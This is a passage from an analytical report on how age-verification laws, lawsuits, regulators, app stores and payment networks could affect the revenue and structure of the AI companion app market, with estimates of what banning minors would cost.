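Free-speech challenges could block some of these laws. The Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have struck down limits on minors' access to other online platforms. Age checks on sexually explicit companion apps are therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on teenagers having non-sexual chats with fictional characters.

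Exemptions could matter as much as the rules. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their main products. If a law barred teenagers from companion apps but not from general assistants, many of them would probably talk to an assistant instead. Teenagers would still want companionship, but companion apps would lose customers to the companies that sought the exemption.

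### What would a ban on minors cost?

The loss depends on what share of users are minors and how much each spends compared with an adult. Data on their share are poor, and there are almost no data on their spending.

Harrison Dupré reports that the attorneys general opposing Character.AI's sale count 2.1 million minors' accounts among its more than 21 million American ones, or about 10 percent. This is a low estimate of minors' share of users. Many teenagers lie about their age, and the total includes abandoned accounts. Comparing the roughly 11 million American teenagers who regularly use companions with the 8 million adults who ever use Character.AI gives a high estimate of 58 percent. That is surely too high, because the teenagers' figure can include ChatGPT users and the adults' figure covers only one app.

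The table shows minors' share of spending under different assumptions. The 30 percent row is a guess between the two estimates.

| Minors' share of users | If each spends a quarter as much as an adult | If each spends half as much | If each spends the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 58% | 26% | 41% | 58% |

Teenagers usually have less money than adults and often need a parent's card, so the first two columns are more plausible than the third. If minors are 30 percent of users and spend half as much as adults, a completely effective ban would remove 18 percent of revenue, or about $16 million a month at the August 2026 level. The category was growing by about 10 percent a month, and at that rate it would recover the loss in two months.

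Averages could hide heavy spending by a few teenagers. Scatter Lab plans to cap teenagers' spending at about $68 a month, which suggests that some of them spend that much. Apps that depend on advertising would also lose income that doesn't appear in app store data.

Age checks could cost companion apps more revenue than losing the minors themselves. An app that earns $1 million a month, a tenth of it from minors, would lose $100,000 a month by barring them. If a fifth of adult spending also disappeared because people refused to prove their age, the app would lose another $180,000. Users of romantic apps have particular reason to refuse, since some hide their AI relationship from a human partner and may not want their identity stored with their chats.

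The GUARD Act would soften this effect by accepting age information linked to a credit card or app store account, if that information came from verified identification. Adults who already pay might therefore pass the age check easily. People who only want to look around would be more likely to give up, and the app would lose some future subscribers.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI tried a version of this policy before any law required it. In October 2025, it began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18. A year later, its reported audience was about 40 percent smaller.

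The ban alone probably didn't cause the drop, since only a tenth of American accounts belonged to users who had said they were under age. Many other minors may have posed as adults until age checks caught them, and some adults may have left because of the checks. Daily user numbers by age from just before and after the change would settle much of this, but the company hasn't published them.

Revenue held up better. Losing minors didn't prevent Character.AI from earning more, and its best month was August 2026, long after the restrictions began. The ban could still have reduced revenue, since by then the company had more advertising and had spent more on marketing subscriptions, which may have offset the loss.

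### Compliance weighs most on small apps

Some compliance costs are nearly the same for an app with a thousand users as for one with a million. In the first half of 2025, apps outside the top tenth took in an average of about $5,000 a month, before store fees and computing costs, while those in the top tenth averaged about $350,000. If legal advice, crisis detection and reporting cost $5,000 a month, they would use up about all of the average revenue of apps outside the top tenth, but only about 1.4 percent of the average for those in it.

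Age verification is different because its cost rises with the number of users, including those who never pay. Rijo cites research by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that puts subscribers at under 5 percent of companion app users. If each check cost 20 cents, an app would spend at least $4 on checks for every subscriber it gained. An app could afford that if people subscribed for several months, but it would hurt apps that depend on huge free audiences.

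Differences between state laws add to the expense. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a mix of differing laws is hard to comply with and protects children poorly. Ambrose favours parental controls and narrower safeguards over bans. The cost objection is persuasive for small developers, but a company with a large app could follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as companies often do with privacy law.

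Congress might not simplify the rules, since the KIDS Act would set a minimum and let states protect minors more strongly. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House has negotiated over a different deal, in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass federal online safety laws in return. That would make compliance cheaper for companion apps, unless the federal rules included something as strict as the GUARD Act.

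Small developers may also ignore the rules. A regulator has to find an app before it can fine its developer, and some apps are hard to find. Rijo describes one girlfriend app that runs under the technical identifier of a QR-code scanner. Strict rules with weak enforcement would favour such developers over companies that comply.

### Liability for harm

The best-known lawsuit against Character.AI concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of its characters. His mother sued that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families brought similar claims.

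Character.AI and Google settled several of these families' cases in January 2026. The cases ended without a verdict, so they didn't establish when a company is legally responsible for what a character writes. Other developers, their insurers and their investors still can't tell how large that liability might be. This uncertainty helped deter the outside investors Character.AI needed.

The company still faced state lawsuits after settling with the families. Kentucky's attorney general sued it in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children. On 1 May, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued over a character that had posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Banning minors would not address the second complaint, because adults can also mistake a fictional doctor for a real one. To address it, apps with millions of user-written characters would have to check all of them for false professional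 claims.

California's law could create many smaller claims. A user who can show an injury can recover at least $1,000 per violation, about what Character.AI earned from 190 average users in a year at its best monthly rate. If 10,000 injured users each proved one violation, damages would total at least $10 million. Proving injury is a real obstacle, though, and many users who weren't shown a required notice will not have been injured.

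New York's penalty, at $15,000 a day, is easier to predict. A month of violations would have cost Character.AI about 8 percent of its August revenue. One day's penalty would equal three months' revenue for an average app outside the top tenth.

Two regulators' cases show how slowly formal enforcement can work:

- The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots in September 2025. They were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission used its power to study an industry, which doesn't itself lead to fines but can supply evidence for later cases.
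- Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025, more than two years after ordering it to stop processing Italians' data. The authority objected that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using the data and had no working age check.

Replika survived both the 2023 order and the fine, but the order affected customers far more, because Luka removed erotic role play worldwide soon afterwards. An authority in one country can therefore change what users everywhere can buy.

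### App stores and card networks

Apple can remove an app without proving harm in court. PolyBuzz, Chai and Zeta became unavailable to new iPhone users in at least some countries in autumn 2026, apparently after Apple tightened its reviews.

Chai and Zeta together earned perhaps $15 million a month, about a sixth of the category's spending. If all of it came through Apple and a fifth of subscribers cancelled each month with no replacements, the two apps' monthly revenue would fall by about $7 million within three months, or 8 percent of the category's August revenue, not counting PolyBuzz. The true loss would be smaller, since both apps also earn money elsewhere and some of their lost customers would pay a rival. Even so, a few decisions by Apple could have as large an effect as a national ban on minors.

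App store ratings are a weak point in efforts to keep children off companion apps. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io found 60 percent of 4,346 companion apps had ratings open to minors. On Apple's store, 1,058 had a 4+ rating, which is meant for apps with no objectionable material. Of 306 apps in both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ under Apple's system.

Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to check ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the Texas law in December 2025. App store checks would relieve small developers of much of the work of verifying ages, but a store that relies on ratings to warn parents will mislead them if a developer rates a girlfriend app as suitable for four-year-olds. Correcting the ratings might keep out more children than adding another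 age check inside the app.

Developers can avoid app stores by selling on the web, but they still need a way to take payments. Card networks set conditions for merchants that sell adult content, and payment processors can refuse to serve them. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid adult games under pressure from payment companies. A similar campaign could hurt explicit companion sites more than any app store could, because these sites already depend on the web. Story apps that avoid explicit material would be at less risk.

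No public figures show how much companion app revenue depends on card networks continuing to allow the payments, because app-store totals largely leave out the sexually explicit services that payment restrictions would affect most.

### Will users leave, or go somewhere else?

One forecast is that regulation will eliminate small firms and leave the demand to larger ones. Small firms are less able to afford compliance, and the category would lose little revenue if hundreds of small apps closed, since the top tenth earns most of the money. But authorities have so far acted mainly against well-known apps such as Character.AI and Replika, while thousands of obscure ones have stayed open.

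The other forecast is that users will move to web services outside app stores. Zeta's web-only audience was growing quickly even before Apple blocked new downloads, and small sites recruited Character.AI's users after it restricted teenagers.

A third possibility is that customers stay in the App Store and choose another app, which may be why Enjoy-AI Town's revenue jumped in November. If so, some of the spending that Apple disrupted stayed in the category. But Enjoy's gain of about $2.4 million a month is small compared with Chai's reported $10 million.

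Evidence from places with new rules is thin:

| Place | What happened after the rule | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Replika stayed in business after the 2023 order and the later fine | No public series shows how many Italians stopped using it or moved to another app |
| New York and California | Worldwide app revenue doubled between January and August 2026 | The total doesn't separate these states from places without such laws |
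| China | Rules took effect on 15 July 2026 | Published revenue rankings cover the period before them |

The American result shows that the market can grow fast with notices and suicide protocols in place, but it can't show what a ban would do. A better test would compare companion use in New York with use in similar states before and after a ban, and track the same people's card payments to websites.

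The market will probably split between the app stores and the web. Large story apps have the most to gain from staying in the stores, since they can afford to comply and don't need explicit content. Explicit apps are more likely to move to the web, where their customers can avoid Apple's rules and perhaps age checks. Total demand would fall substantially only if adults gave up AI companions when access became harder. The reaction to Replika's changes suggests that many attached users would look for a replacement first, but people who were only curious might not.
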